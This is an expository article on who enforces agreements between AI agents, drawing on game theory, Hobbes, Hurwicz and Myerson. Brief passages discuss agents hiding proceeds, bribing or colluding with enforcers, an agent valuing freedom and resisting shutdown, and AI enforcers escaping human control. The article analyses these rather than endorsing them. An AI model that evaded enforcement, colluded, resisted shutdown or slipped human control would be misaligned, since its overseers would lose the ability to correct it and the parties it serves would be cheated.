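# Who enforces the enforcer in agreements between AI agents

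## Why an agreement between AI agents raises the question

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying services, booking travel, or handing work to other agents. When two agents make a deal, each risks the other breaking it. People have long handled that risk with an enforcer, meaning whoever or whatever makes the parties keep an agreement, by punishing, paying out, or blocking actions. The enforcer can be a court, an arbiter, the platform that hosts the agents, or a program that holds money and releases it on fixed conditions. But an enforcer can also fail, so it seems to need an enforcer of its own, which would need another, and so on without end. This regress of enforcers is an old problem in political theory and economics (Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture to it), and it arises again wherever someone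 proposes that AI agents bind one another by contract.

### Two agents and one contract

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 2 units. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent earns one unit more by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). So both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

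Language models mostly play the game as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these payoffs to six models from 2024 and 2025 and told them to maximise their own points. Five defected almost always, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time.

Now suppose the agents sign a contract before they choose. Under the contract, if exactly one of them defects, 2 units move from the defector to its partner.

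| Outcome | Without the contract (A, B) | With the contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Only B defects | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the contract in force, A earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Cooperating is now the best choice for both agents. Any transfer above 1 unit would have had the same effect, because defecting gains only 1 unit, so a transfer of 2 leaves a margin.

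All of this assumes that the 2 units are transferred. An agent that defects alone holds 3 units and would rather keep them, while its partner holds 0 and has only the signed text to point to. This raises the question of who makes the transfer.

### What "binding" means

In much of the research on contracts between learning agents, the simulation itself carries out the agreed transfers. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, and let them agree in advance to transfer reward under stated conditions. Once the agents have signed, the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract. This setup assumes an external enforcer that acts as specified and whose own choices are not part of the model.

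The easiest way to see what the assumption hides is through a refinement of equilibrium called subgame perfection. Some equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every threat would be worth carrying out if the moment came. Suppose A and B have no contract, but B can spend 1 unit to destroy 2 of A's, and B threatens to do so if A defects alone. If A believes the threat, A cooperates, because defecting would leave it with 3 − 2 = 1. But if A defects anyway, B has 0, and carrying out the threat would leave it with −1. B would do better not to, so the threat fails the standard, and A can work this out beforehand.

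The contract in the table avoids the difficulty only because the party that carries out the transfer is not a player, so nobody asks whether that party would benefit from moving the 2 units when the transfer is due.

Later results of this kind also assume that contracts are binding. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the 2022 work, still refer to "binding transfers of reward". They prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the best total outcome if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and can observe the full state of their world. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for their own design, in which the agents propose contracts, vote on them and then accept or reject the winner. Mutual cooperation becomes reachable in a subgame perfect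 equilibrium, but the outcome in which everyone rejects the contract and defects remains an equilibrium too. The results differ because the agents arrive at a contract in different ways, and neither result depends on the enforcer's preferences.

"Binding" can also mean two different things within a single study. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes and colleagues (2020) first made contracts binding by removing the forbidden moves, so that an agent that had signed could only do what it had promised. For contracts that ran over time, they allowed breach but penalized it. They called these contracts "effectively binding" because the agents had learned to avoid the penalty. Real enforcers both block and punish, and the two require different powers. In the study, the environment did both, so the agents needed neither power.

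An AI model can also be the enforcer. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models cross a board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square required a chip of the same colour, so each player might need chips the other held. When the players only promised each other chips, either could fail to hand them over. Under a contract, the chips moved automatically, and a player's score fell to 0 if it no longer had a chip it had promised. In one version, a separate language model read the whole negotiation at each turn and ruled on whether the contract covered a move. This judge can misread a vague agreement, but it has no chips or score, so the game gives it nothing to gain from a dishonest ruling.

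Economic models also take enforcement for granted. *Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson) points out that the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard formal account of competitive markets, implicitly assumes a government that enforces contracts perfectly. This simplification is reasonable enough, since working out which contracts agents would sign requires holding something fixed. It becomes a problem when someone applies the result to deployed agents and has to specify what moves the 2 units.

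A lawyer would say that a court enforces the agreement by ordering the owner of the agent that broke it to pay. In law, a party can break a binding contract but must pay for doing so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when an agent discloses whom it represents and has authority to sign, the contract is between the other side and that principal, and the agent is not a party to it. B's owner can therefore sue A's owner, but this gives A itself no reason to cooperate. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Building in such values could backfire, since an agent that values its own funds may come into conflict with its owner, and one that values its freedom may resist shutdown.

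Others would have software enforce agreements. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs by itself once its conditions hold. The hiring agent deposits its payment, the working agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the job, and the program checks the proof and pays. The program serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, and the parties have to trust only its code and the blockchain that runs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends smart contracts, but for high-value deals it advises the parties to name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, while conceding that such remedies work only at human speed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes enforcement part of its definition of a society. Agents count as one only if the system or platform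 that hosts them sets the rules, the way of settling conflicts and the consequences of violations, so agents that meet on the open internet without any of this do not qualify.

### How the enforcer can fail

Each of these candidates enforces the agreement through someone or something that could instead do nothing, take a bribe, or seize what it guards. The running example is small enough to put a price on each failure, though the figures that follow are only illustrative.

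Doing nothing is the easiest option for the enforcer. Finding out who defected takes effort, and the enforcer gains nothing from units that pass from A to B. Suppose it acts on a breach with probability p. A lone defector then expects 3 − 2p, against 2 for cooperating, so cooperating is better only if p is above one half. An agent whose partner defects expects 2p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the threshold is again one half. Raising the transfer from 2 to 10 units would lower the threshold to one in ten. Heavier sanctions (penalties for breaking a rule) can thus make up for an enforcer that often fails to act, but they also give it control over more units.

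Bribery is possible whenever the enforcer has discretion. If A defects alone and pays the enforcer 0.5 to look away, A keeps 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating, and B is left with 0. A gains from planning this in advance as long as the bribe is below 1. Once A has defected, it would pay up to 2, because it would lose 2 under an honest ruling. B would also pay up to 2 to get that ruling. The bribe may also come from someone outside the agreement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that companies developing AI agents that enforce public law could direct them to enforce certain laws, or not to, as suits their business.

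Seizure is the worst of the three for the parties. Suppose each agent deposits 2 units in advance so that the enforcer can be sure of transferring 2. The enforcer then holds 4 units. If A and B both cooperate and the enforcer keeps the deposits, each agent ends with 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 each would have earned by defecting without a contract. If the enforcer steals the deposits with a fixed probability, signing is better than not signing only when that probability is below one half.

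These risks grow with the abilities of the parties. A platform can make a weak agent keep an agreement by threatening to close its account. An agent that can open another account, hide its funds, contest the evidence or work out what bribe the enforcer would accept is harder to bind, and its enforcer must be able to act against it while it resists. But an enforcer that can take 2 units from A after a breach can also take them when there has been no breach, and only its own decision determines whether it does. Economists recognize the same problem in the state. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets need both a well-designed economic system and political foundations that limit the state's ability to confiscate wealth.

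An enforcer that only holds deposits can only steal deposits, which is a good reason to build narrow enforcers. But the deposit has to exceed what a party could gain by cheating, so the enforcer must hold more as that gain grows. Where the agents can do harm that no deposit covers, the enforcer has to be able to block their actions, which requires control over the agents themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* raises a further possibility with AI enforcers, that humans lose control of them and they use their powers in ways nobody directed.

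### The regress as an argument

The difficulty can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. If a party would gain by breaking an agreement, the agreement holds only if an enforcer makes that party keep it.
2. Every enforcer has choices of its own and would sometimes gain by misusing them, so its undertaking to enforce is itself an agreement that a party would gain by breaking.
3. Whatever holds an enforcer to its undertaking must be a further enforcer above it. It cannot be the enforcer itself, or anyone lower down the chain.

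Every enforcer needs another enforcer above it, without end. Any real chain of enforcers stops somewhere, so nothing makes the last one keep its word, and the agreement holds only as long as that enforcer chooses to uphold it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is too strong. Every day, people keep agreements they are tempted to break, under courts that have no court above them. At least one premise must therefore be false in at least some cases, and each proposed way of stopping the regress amounts to a claim about which premise is false.

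Repeated dealing counts against premise 1. If A and B expect to meet again, A may keep its word because B would otherwise stop cooperating. An agreement is self-enforcing when, with no outside enforcer, each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The weight the parties give the next round is the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that they deal again after the current round. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 in their main experiments. At that value, a unit of payoff in the next round counts for 0.8 of a unit now, one in the round after that counts for 0.64, and the agents play five rounds on average.

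An enforcer that depends on those it serves is a counterexample to premise 3. If its income comes from fees paid by A and B, they can discipline it by taking their business elsewhere. Arbiters that check one another are meant as another counterexample, since no arbiter is above the rest. But they could collude, secretly sharing the gains from not checking one another.

Designers who want an enforcer that does not cheat deny premise 2. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, starts from Hobbes's remark that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" and offers smart contracts as "the sword without the sovereign", because their code runs automatically and nobody can alter it. However, human adjudicators still set the parameters that the code applies. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) let an agent's action run only after a program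 has checked a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. Another way to deny premise 2 is to find enforcers who can cheat but do not want to.

Mutual deterrence and shared veto make the parties themselves the last layer of enforcement. Under mutual deterrence, each party can punish the other, and under a shared veto, no action goes ahead until enough parties approve it, so no higher enforcer is needed. This also contradicts premise 3, but it requires each party to keep the power to hurt or obstruct the others for as long as the agreement is to last.

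## The regress in political theory and economics

The regress of enforcers is usually known by a line from the Roman poet Juvenal, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, "who will guard the guards themselves?" Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and set guards over her, and the speaker answers that she will plan ahead and begin her affairs with the guards. In a longer version of the passage, found in a manuscript at Oxford, the guards keep quiet about her affairs in return for sex. Scholars still dispute whether Juvenal wrote the longer version. Agent A does much the same as the wife when it defects and gives the enforcer half a unit to ignore it.

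Juvenal asked who will guard the guards, but he did not propose a second set. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) considers adding one and points out that those guards would need watching too, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having each guard watch several others helps only up to a point, because a guard can watch only a limited number.

Plato had taken a more hopeful view about five centuries before Juvenal. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Plato relied on upbringing to produce such people, along with a founding myth, the "noble lie", which he hoped the guardians themselves would believe. Glaucon's remark implies that some enforcers are not open to temptation. Plato's solution therefore depends on whether the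 city can produce such guardians and tell them apart from the others.

### Hobbes's argument for an unlimited sovereign

Thomas Hobbes used the regress in an argument about the form of government. *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651), includes a chapter on what weakens states and breaks them up. One cause, he thought, was the opinion that whoever holds sovereign power is subject to the civil laws, meaning the laws the state itself makes. His argument against that opinion is only a few sentences long and can be spelled out as follows.

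1. Being subject to a law means being subject to someone who can judge whether you have broken it and punish you if you have.
2. The sovereign makes the civil laws. A sovereign that answers only to itself is free of them.
3. So a civil law can bind the sovereign only if there is a judge above the sovereign with the power to punish it.
4. That judge is then the real sovereign, because sovereignty is the highest power in the state.
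5. The same reasoning applies to the new sovereign, who needs a third to punish it, "and so continually without end".
6. A state in which no judgment is final falls into confusion and dissolves.

Hobbes concluded that a state that is to last must have a sovereign whom no civil law binds.

Hobbes accepted that no human power makes this last enforcer keep its word, and he recommended having one anyway. He held that the laws of nature, which he regarded as divine, bind the sovereign, and Curran (2019) stresses in *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* that they oblige it to secure the people's safety. But no judge on earth applies those laws to the sovereign. If A and B gave their deposits to Hobbes's sovereign, it would be strong enough to collect from either of them, but they would have no remedy if it kept the money.

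Hobbes preferred that risk because he thought the alternatives were worse. Curran separates Hobbes's logical argument, the regress, from his pragmatic one, that shared power leads to factions and civil war. Hobbes was attacking "mixed monarchy", the system that many in the English parliament believed they lived under. In it, an assembly raised the money, the king commanded the forces, and laws needed the consent of both and of a third body. Hobbes called this arrangement three factions and blamed the English Civil War on people's belief in it. He also thought that outsiders would exploit any limit on a ruler. When Henry II fell out with Thomas Becket over the independence of the Church, the Pope backed Becket, and the French backed the barons who rebelled against King John. In both cases someone did hold the king to a concession that an earlier king had made, but for their own reasons.

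The pragmatic argument is a historical claim that later history can test. The logical argument depends heavily on step 4, the claim that whoever can punish the sovereign is the real sovereign. As Curran recounts, medieval writers would not have accepted this. They used "sovereign" for whoever had the final decision on a particular matter in a particular area, so a baron was sovereign in his barony and many sovereigns shared one territory. Only God was sovereign without qualification. In the sixteenth century, Jean Bodin redefined sovereignty as a single absolute power over a whole territory, and Hobbes adopted much of that idea. If one body can make the final decision on taxes and another on war, the power to punish a ruler over taxes does not make anyone supreme.

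### Replies to Hobbes

Two books published in 1986, Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* and Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory*, are the standard references for the view that Hobbes's case for absolutism fails. Hampton's objection starts from what Hobbes conceded to subjects. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarizes her reading of his argument, which is that it requires people to give up all their rights and leaves them as slaves to a master. Yet in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* Hobbes allowed subjects to refuse an order to kill themselves or to confess to a crime, and he wrote that they must obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Only the subjects can decide when that protection has ended. Hampton remarked that the whole chapter explains when subjects may prudently go back on the contract that created the sovereign.

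If she is right, Hobbes's sovereign has a judge that ranks below it. The regress requires every judge to rank above the party it judges, so it would fail at the first step. Curran takes the same passages as evidence that Hobbes was less of an absolutist than his reputation suggests, although he never allowed that sovereignty could be divided. Neither reading shows that subjects can in practice punish a ruler who fails them.

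Another reply is that every question needs a final decision, but one body need not make them all. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* makes this case for complex systems such as the government of the United States, which may escape Hobbes's dilemma "if they are determinately rule-governed". In such a system, the rules assign each kind of question to some body, so every dispute gets a final decision even though no single body is supreme. The chapter adds that the power to enforce a decision must go with the authority to make it.

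Both conditions matter for agents. Suppose an arbiter rules on whether A delivered what it promised, a platform holds the deposits, and a separate registry decides which agents may trade. None of the three is above the others. But if the platform can ignore the arbiter's ruling and keep the deposits, the platform is the real judge of delivery, regardless of the contract. And if the arbiter and the registry both claim the right to decide whether A is a fraud, the parties need a rule for which body decides. Hobbes would ask who interprets that rule. The reply works only to the extent that the rules are clear enough to rarely need interpreting, or the bodies would rather accept a doubtful reading than fight over it.

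In his Pomona College lecture notes *Hobbes on sovereignty* (2008), Michael Green traces the disagreement to what "sovereign" refers to. If it means the whole government, Green finds Hobbes's point reasonable, since no third party outside the government passes judgment on it. If it means one part of the government, the argument looks weak, because the three branches of the US government check one another and the system seems stable. Green suspects that Hobbes's real doubt was practical. On this reading, Hobbes could not imagine an institution that was strong enough to enforce limits on the sovereign but would not be captured by people seeking the sovereign's power. An existing institution of this kind would answer that doubt.

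Some modern followers of Hobbes keep a single ultimate authority but hold that it is usually inactive. Field (2020), in *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, describes the view, which she associates with Richard Tuck, that behind a complicated modern government stands a democratic sovereign that is normally "asleep" and can wake to hold the government to account by mass vote. She criticizes this view on textual and conceptual grounds. It is also incomplete as an answer to the regress, because a sovereign that has to be woken depends on whoever has the power to call the vote and count it.

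### Hurwicz's legal game and true game

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to design rules that would lead self-interested people to good outcomes. Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for helping to found this field, mechanism design. He defined the rules of an institution as the moves open to each player and the physical outcome of each combination of moves. He called this pair a mechanism, or game form. Adding the players' preferences turns the mechanism into a game. A legislature can change the moves and outcomes directly, but it cannot legislate preferences.

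The rules list only the permitted moves, but people can make others. Hurwicz therefore distinguished the legal game, which contains the permitted moves, from the true game, which contains every feasible move, legal or not, and the outcomes that actually follow. People play the true game, even though the designer wants them to play the legal one.

He used the distinction to reject a claim he said one occasionally heard, that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player can gain by departing from it alone. The claim holds only for the legal game. It assumes that nobody considers an illegal move and that some machinery produces the outcomes the rules prescribe. In the contract between A and B, a lone defector pays its partner 2 units. Suppose an agent can also defect and then illegally hide the proceeds, at an invented cost of 0.5, so that the enforcer cannot collect. A's payoffs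 are then as follows.

| A's move | B cooperates | B defects openly | B defects and hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect and hide | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without its last row and column, the table shows the legal game, in which cooperating is best. In the full table, which shows the true game, each player does better by hiding if the other cooperates (2.5 against 2), so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only of the legal game.

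Hurwicz also separated enforcement from the wider task of implementation. A pension law specifies who should receive how much, but someone has to raise the money, check the claims and pay them. He counted all of this as implementation, and an institution can fail at it without anyone cheating. The contract between A and B also needs implementation, because even an honest enforcer has to find out who defected and have access to the money.

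A strong standard for successful enforcement would require every illegal move to be worse for the player than some legal move, whatever the others do. Hurwicz thought this too demanding, because someone who normally obeys the law may see no point in obeying it when everyone else is breaking it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, proposed a weaker standard: rules are enforceable if each player's best move is legal whenever that player expects everyone else to obey the rules. Game theorists call a set of moves with this property a curb set, for "closed under rational behaviour". In the table, the legal moves meet this standard if hiding costs more than 1 unit, because 3 minus the cost is then less than the 2 that A earns by cooperating.

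Someone has to deter hiding, for example by searching for hidden units. That enforcer can also choose not to search, or can search and keep what it finds. Once the true game includes the enforcer's own moves, the question of who guards the guardian becomes whether honest enforcement is the enforcer's best move.

### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz thought enforcement was possible despite the regress. His evidence was what he called "casual empiricism", the observation that in many places people follow the rules to a considerable extent. He offered several explanations for this.

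Physical devices can do the work of a guard. Hurwicz's examples were spikes in a parking lot that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, and a custom among some tribes in Washington state of leaving a culprit without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim. He rated this as perhaps the least important of his ways out of the regress. The spikes cannot be bribed, but someone chose where to put them and can remove them.

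Hurwicz gave more weight to guardians who are in sympathy with the rules, whom he called intervenors. An intervenor must have both values that rule out corruption and enough power, money, charisma or standing to discourage misconduct by the guardians below it. Hurwicz thought such people were rare but did exist, citing judges who honestly try to apply the constitution, and observed that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. In his terms, Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors. Hurwicz did not explain how a society recognizes an intervenor before giving it power, when anyone who wants the job has reason to look like one.

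The regress can also end without unusually virtuous guardians. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove them. The voters are then a third level of guardians, even though the police guard them in turn. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up through several levels of supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them. These officials were not elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Self-interest ended the regress after a few levels, but it could have failed to do so if the bribes had reached higher or if the officials' careers had depended on the people taking them.

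The last way to end the regress is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, and none is at the top. Hurwicz's condition is that watching a guard succeeds in making that guard honest. The argument depends almost entirely on this condition, because it excludes the case in which the three guards agree to split the treasure.

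Hurwicz concluded that an endless chain of dishonest guardians could logically lead to bad outcomes, but that successful enforcement is also possible, and that which one a society gets depends on its members and what they value. He gave Prohibition in the United States as an example of enforcement that never worked. The lecture therefore refutes the claim that the regress always defeats enforcement, but it gives little help in predicting whether a particular enforcer will succeed.

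### Officials as players

Other economists pointed out that if Hurwicz's true game contains everyone who could act, it also contains the police, judges and jailers, so no one is left outside it to enforce the rules. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, call this the "Game of Life". Its players are all people, its moves are everything a person could do, and the laws of physics determine the outcomes. If enough strong people try to lock someone up, they succeed, regardless of the law.

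Passing a law does not change the set of equilibria, provided that people care only about physical outcomes and the law conveys no new information, because it gives nobody a new move and alters no physical consequence. Mailath and colleagues imagine a law that everyone must pay 12.27% of their income in tax, with terrible penalties for those who don't. If taxpayers, tax officials, judges and jailers all behave as the law prescribes, each does best to comply, because the others would punish anyone who didn't. The same behaviour would be an equilibrium even if nobody had passed the law. Economists call such a law "cheap talk", a message that does not directly bind anyone or change anyone's payoffs. It works by leading people to expect the same behaviour of one another.

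Their historical cases show behaviour that differed from written law. During the Second World War the US government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property without due process, in violation of the constitution, and the courts, including the Supreme Court, allowed it. For much of the twentieth century, in parts of the United States, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him risked being hanged. The hanging was legally murder, but a policeman who arrested the killers would probably have faced a jury that did not convict. Conversely, Connecticut long had a ban on contraceptives that almost everyone ignored, including shopkeepers and police.

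Kaushik Basu had made a similar argument, as Mailath and colleagues acknowledge, and later gave it the title *The Republic of Beliefs*. The economist Herbert Gintis explained Basu's idea with a speed limit, in a review that *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?* reproduces. A driver keeps to the limit because a police officer might issue a ticket. The officer issues it because the captain would otherwise punish the officer, and the captain acts for a similar reason. The number of people is finite, so at some point one official's reason for acting must lie in the behaviour of someone already in the chain.

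Such a game usually has many equilibria, and something has to select one. Myerson's answer is the focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. A constitution is only writing, and anyone could write another. But other people would treat acting on the new one as treason, and what counts as treason depends on an arbitrary social consensus. Myerson defends the theory's multiple equilibria, which some economists would regard as a defect. He argues that culture and tradition visibly shape institutions, which they could not do if the game had only one equilibrium.

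He also asks what the officials gain by playing their part. Following Gary Becker and George Stigler, he argues that officials stay honest only if the rewards they would lose on exposure are worth at least the profit from abuse divided by the probability of exposure. Suppose the enforcer for A and B holds 4 units of deposits and a theft comes to light half the time. The enforcer must then stand to lose at least 8 units, or at least 40 if thefts come to light one time in ten.

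Paying officials that much is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested making them buy their posts with a bond that is returned if they retire honestly. Myerson points out that whoever holds the bonds then gains by convicting honest officials and selling their posts again. The bondholder therefore needs an enforcer too, and a government has no higher court above it.

His own model of this problem has a leader and a provincial governor. The leader cannot see whether the governor is corrupt, but can see crises in the province, which are more frequent under a corrupt governor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that corruption brings the governor 2 units a year and raises the number of crises from one a year to three. Each crisis must then reduce the governor's promised future reward by 1 unit, so that the 2 extra crises cancel the gain. The governor can also rebel, which is worth 5 units.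 The promised reward must therefore stay at 6 or more between crises, so that the next penalty does not push it below 5. If a crisis comes when the reward is exactly 6, the leader has to lower its expected value to 5 without leaving the governor in office with less than 6. The solution is a trial that reinstates the governor at 6 with probability 5/6 and otherwise dismisses the governor with nothing.

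The leader, however, always prefers to dismiss the official, which cancels a debt and frees a post to sell. The trial is fair only if people the leader needs are watching. Myerson proposes the other high officials, who would become corrupt or rebel if they saw a colleague cheated. He concludes that a political institution rests on a core group whose members trust one another's judgments. The members are deterred from false judgments by the prospect that this trust would collapse and each of them would start abusing their own power, leaving the group too weak to keep out its rivals.

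### Whether shared expectation ends the regress

An example with invented numbers helps show what this approach achieves. Three platforms each bring the enforcer 2 units of business. The enforcer could steal the 4 units it holds for A and B, and everyone would know. Each platform would then decide whether to expel it. Customers want a single list of trusted enforcers, so a platform earns 1 if its decision matches both of the others' and 0 otherwise.

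If each platform expects the others to expel an enforcer that steals, each does best to expel it too. The enforcer would then lose 6 by stealing to gain 4, so it stays honest. The platforms need no authority above them, because a platform that failed to expel a thief would itself lose. To this extent the regress ends, because three platforms of equal standing keep the enforcer honest, each acting on what it expects the others to do.

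But if each platform expects the others to keep the thief, each does best to keep it, and the enforcer steals. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and a written rule that platforms must expel thieves does not change them. The rule can only affect what the platforms expect of one another. So the theory explains how enforcement can hold without a final enforcer, but not why a given group of agents would be in the honest equilibrium instead of the other one. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts between agents left the same kind of choice between equilibria open.

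Hadfield and Weingast, who describe law without a central authority that imposes sanctions, suggest what might do the selecting. In their account, ordinary people punish violators by refusing to deal with them or damaging their reputation, and an institution announces which acts deserve punishment, so that everyone punishes the same ones. The institution need not hold deposits or command any force, which makes it much safer than an enforcer that does, but it still has power. Mailath and colleagues define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. One of their examples is a frail Mafia don who orders a murder. The don could not hurt the man he sends, who obeys because of what the rest of the organisation would do to him if he refused. Whoever announces the list of thieves could likewise ruin an honest enforcer by adding its name. The platforms could limit that power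 by ignoring the list, but they would each have to expect the others to ignore it too.

Equilibrium also protects only against departures by one party at a time. In the example, the enforcer could steal the 4 units and offer each platform 0.5 to keep it on. A platform would refuse to accept alone, because it would get 0.5 instead of 1. But if all three accept together, each gets 1.5 and the enforcer keeps 2.5. The honest equilibrium therefore depends heavily on whether the platforms can make secret agreements with one another.

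No pattern of expectations would constrain an enforcer that did not need the platforms' business, or an agent strong enough to defy everyone else. Unlike a law, a smart contract changes what physically happens after a breach, as the spikes in the parking lot do, so it can constrain a party that does not care what others think. But installing the program, maintaining it and deciding whether to override it are still moves in the larger game.

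## Agreements that enforce themselves through repeated dealing

The three platforms that kept an enforcer honest did so only because their customers wanted matching lists. Repeated dealing, in which a party that cheats loses its partner's future cooperation, gives parties a more general reason to punish one another.

### Cooperation under the threat of permanent defection

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening example repeatedly, with no contract. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they cooperate until either one defects and then always defect.

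If both keep to the rule, A earns 2 in this round and 2 in every later round that takes place. Its expected total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, because B defects from then on and A can do no better than defect too. That total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). So A keeps to the rule if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. By defecting, A gains 1 unit at once and loses 1 unit in each later round, so A does at least as well by cooperating only if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. At the δ of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues used, A expects 10 units from cooperating and 7 from defecting.

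The threat also has to be worth carrying out. B's earlier threat to spend 1 unit destroying 2 of A's was not. Permanent defection is, because once B expects A to defect for good, cooperating would earn B 0 instead of 1 and change nothing afterwards. The agreement is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium with no enforcer outside the game. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, by returning to that equilibrium after any departure.

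### The folk theorem and its price

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, state that when players discount the future little or not at all, every feasible and individually rational payoff combination is the payoff of some subgame perfect equilibrium. A combination is feasible if the players can reach it on average by some mixture of outcomes. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure for itself whatever the others did. In the running example that minimum is 1, since an agent that always defects never earns less.

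Mutual cooperation, at 2 each, satisfies both conditions, and so does permanent defection, at 1 each. Some clearly unfair arrangements also satisfy them. Suppose both agents cooperate in three rounds out of five, and in the other two A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 2.4 units a round and B averages 1.2. B accepts this because the alternative is permanent defection at 1, and if both expect to keep dealing for long enough, neither gains by departing from the pattern.

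Benoît and Krishna (1996), who brought the various folk theorems together, say that these results typically leave the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted". So repetition, like the platforms' shared expectations, does not determine which equilibrium two particular agents will be in. Tewolde and colleagues' proofs for repetition and reputation do not determine this either.

With three or more parties, the group must also be able to punish one member without punishing the others equally. Abreu, Dutta and Smith showed that this is possible if no two players have equivalent interests, meaning that no two rank all prospects in the same way. Two copies of an agent that pursue the same goal for the same owner might violate that condition. Any future bad enough to deter the first copy would be just as bad for the second, so the group could not reward the second for punishing the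 first.

### One rule for every order of duty

Grim trigger makes punishment easy, since B punishes A by doing what is best for B anyway. Many other punishments leave the punisher worse off, so someone has to make the punisher punish, and the group again faces the question of who enforces the enforcer.

One rule can enforce both cooperation and punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group member loses 1 unit when it punishes another, the punished member loses 3, and a member that defects gains 1. Under the rule, everyone must cooperate, and after each violation one designated member must punish the violator in the next round. A designated member that fails to punish has also violated the rule, so another member must punish it in the round after.

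| Who is due for punishment | Gain from breaking the rule now | Expected loss next round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, by defecting | 3δ |
| A defector | 1, by not paying to punish | 3δ |
| A member that spared a defector | 1, by not paying to punish | 3δ |
| A member that spared the one who spared a defector | 1, by not paying to punish | 3δ |

Every row after the first would be the same however far the table continued, because each duty is to punish whoever is due for punishment and each failure has the same consequence. A single inequality, 3δ ≥ 1, therefore covers them all, and the rule holds whenever δ is at least 1/3.

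The table covers only single departures, after which the member goes back to following the rule. By the one-shot deviation principle, checking these is enough to rule out gains from longer series when members discount future payoffs. If no single departure is profitable, a member planning several can drop the last one and do at least as well, and repeating this step removes them all. An endless series can't do better either, because discounting makes payoffs in distant rounds negligible.

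Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, gave this idea its general form. He described a set of strategies as an initial path of play plus punishment paths, which follow any departure from the initial path or from an earlier punishment. In what he called a simple penal code, each player has one punishment path, which starts whenever that player departs from the current path. Two agents therefore need three paths, one for normal play and one for punishing each of them. Fudenberg and Maskin report that these strategies can sustain any outcome that a perfect equilibrium can sustain.

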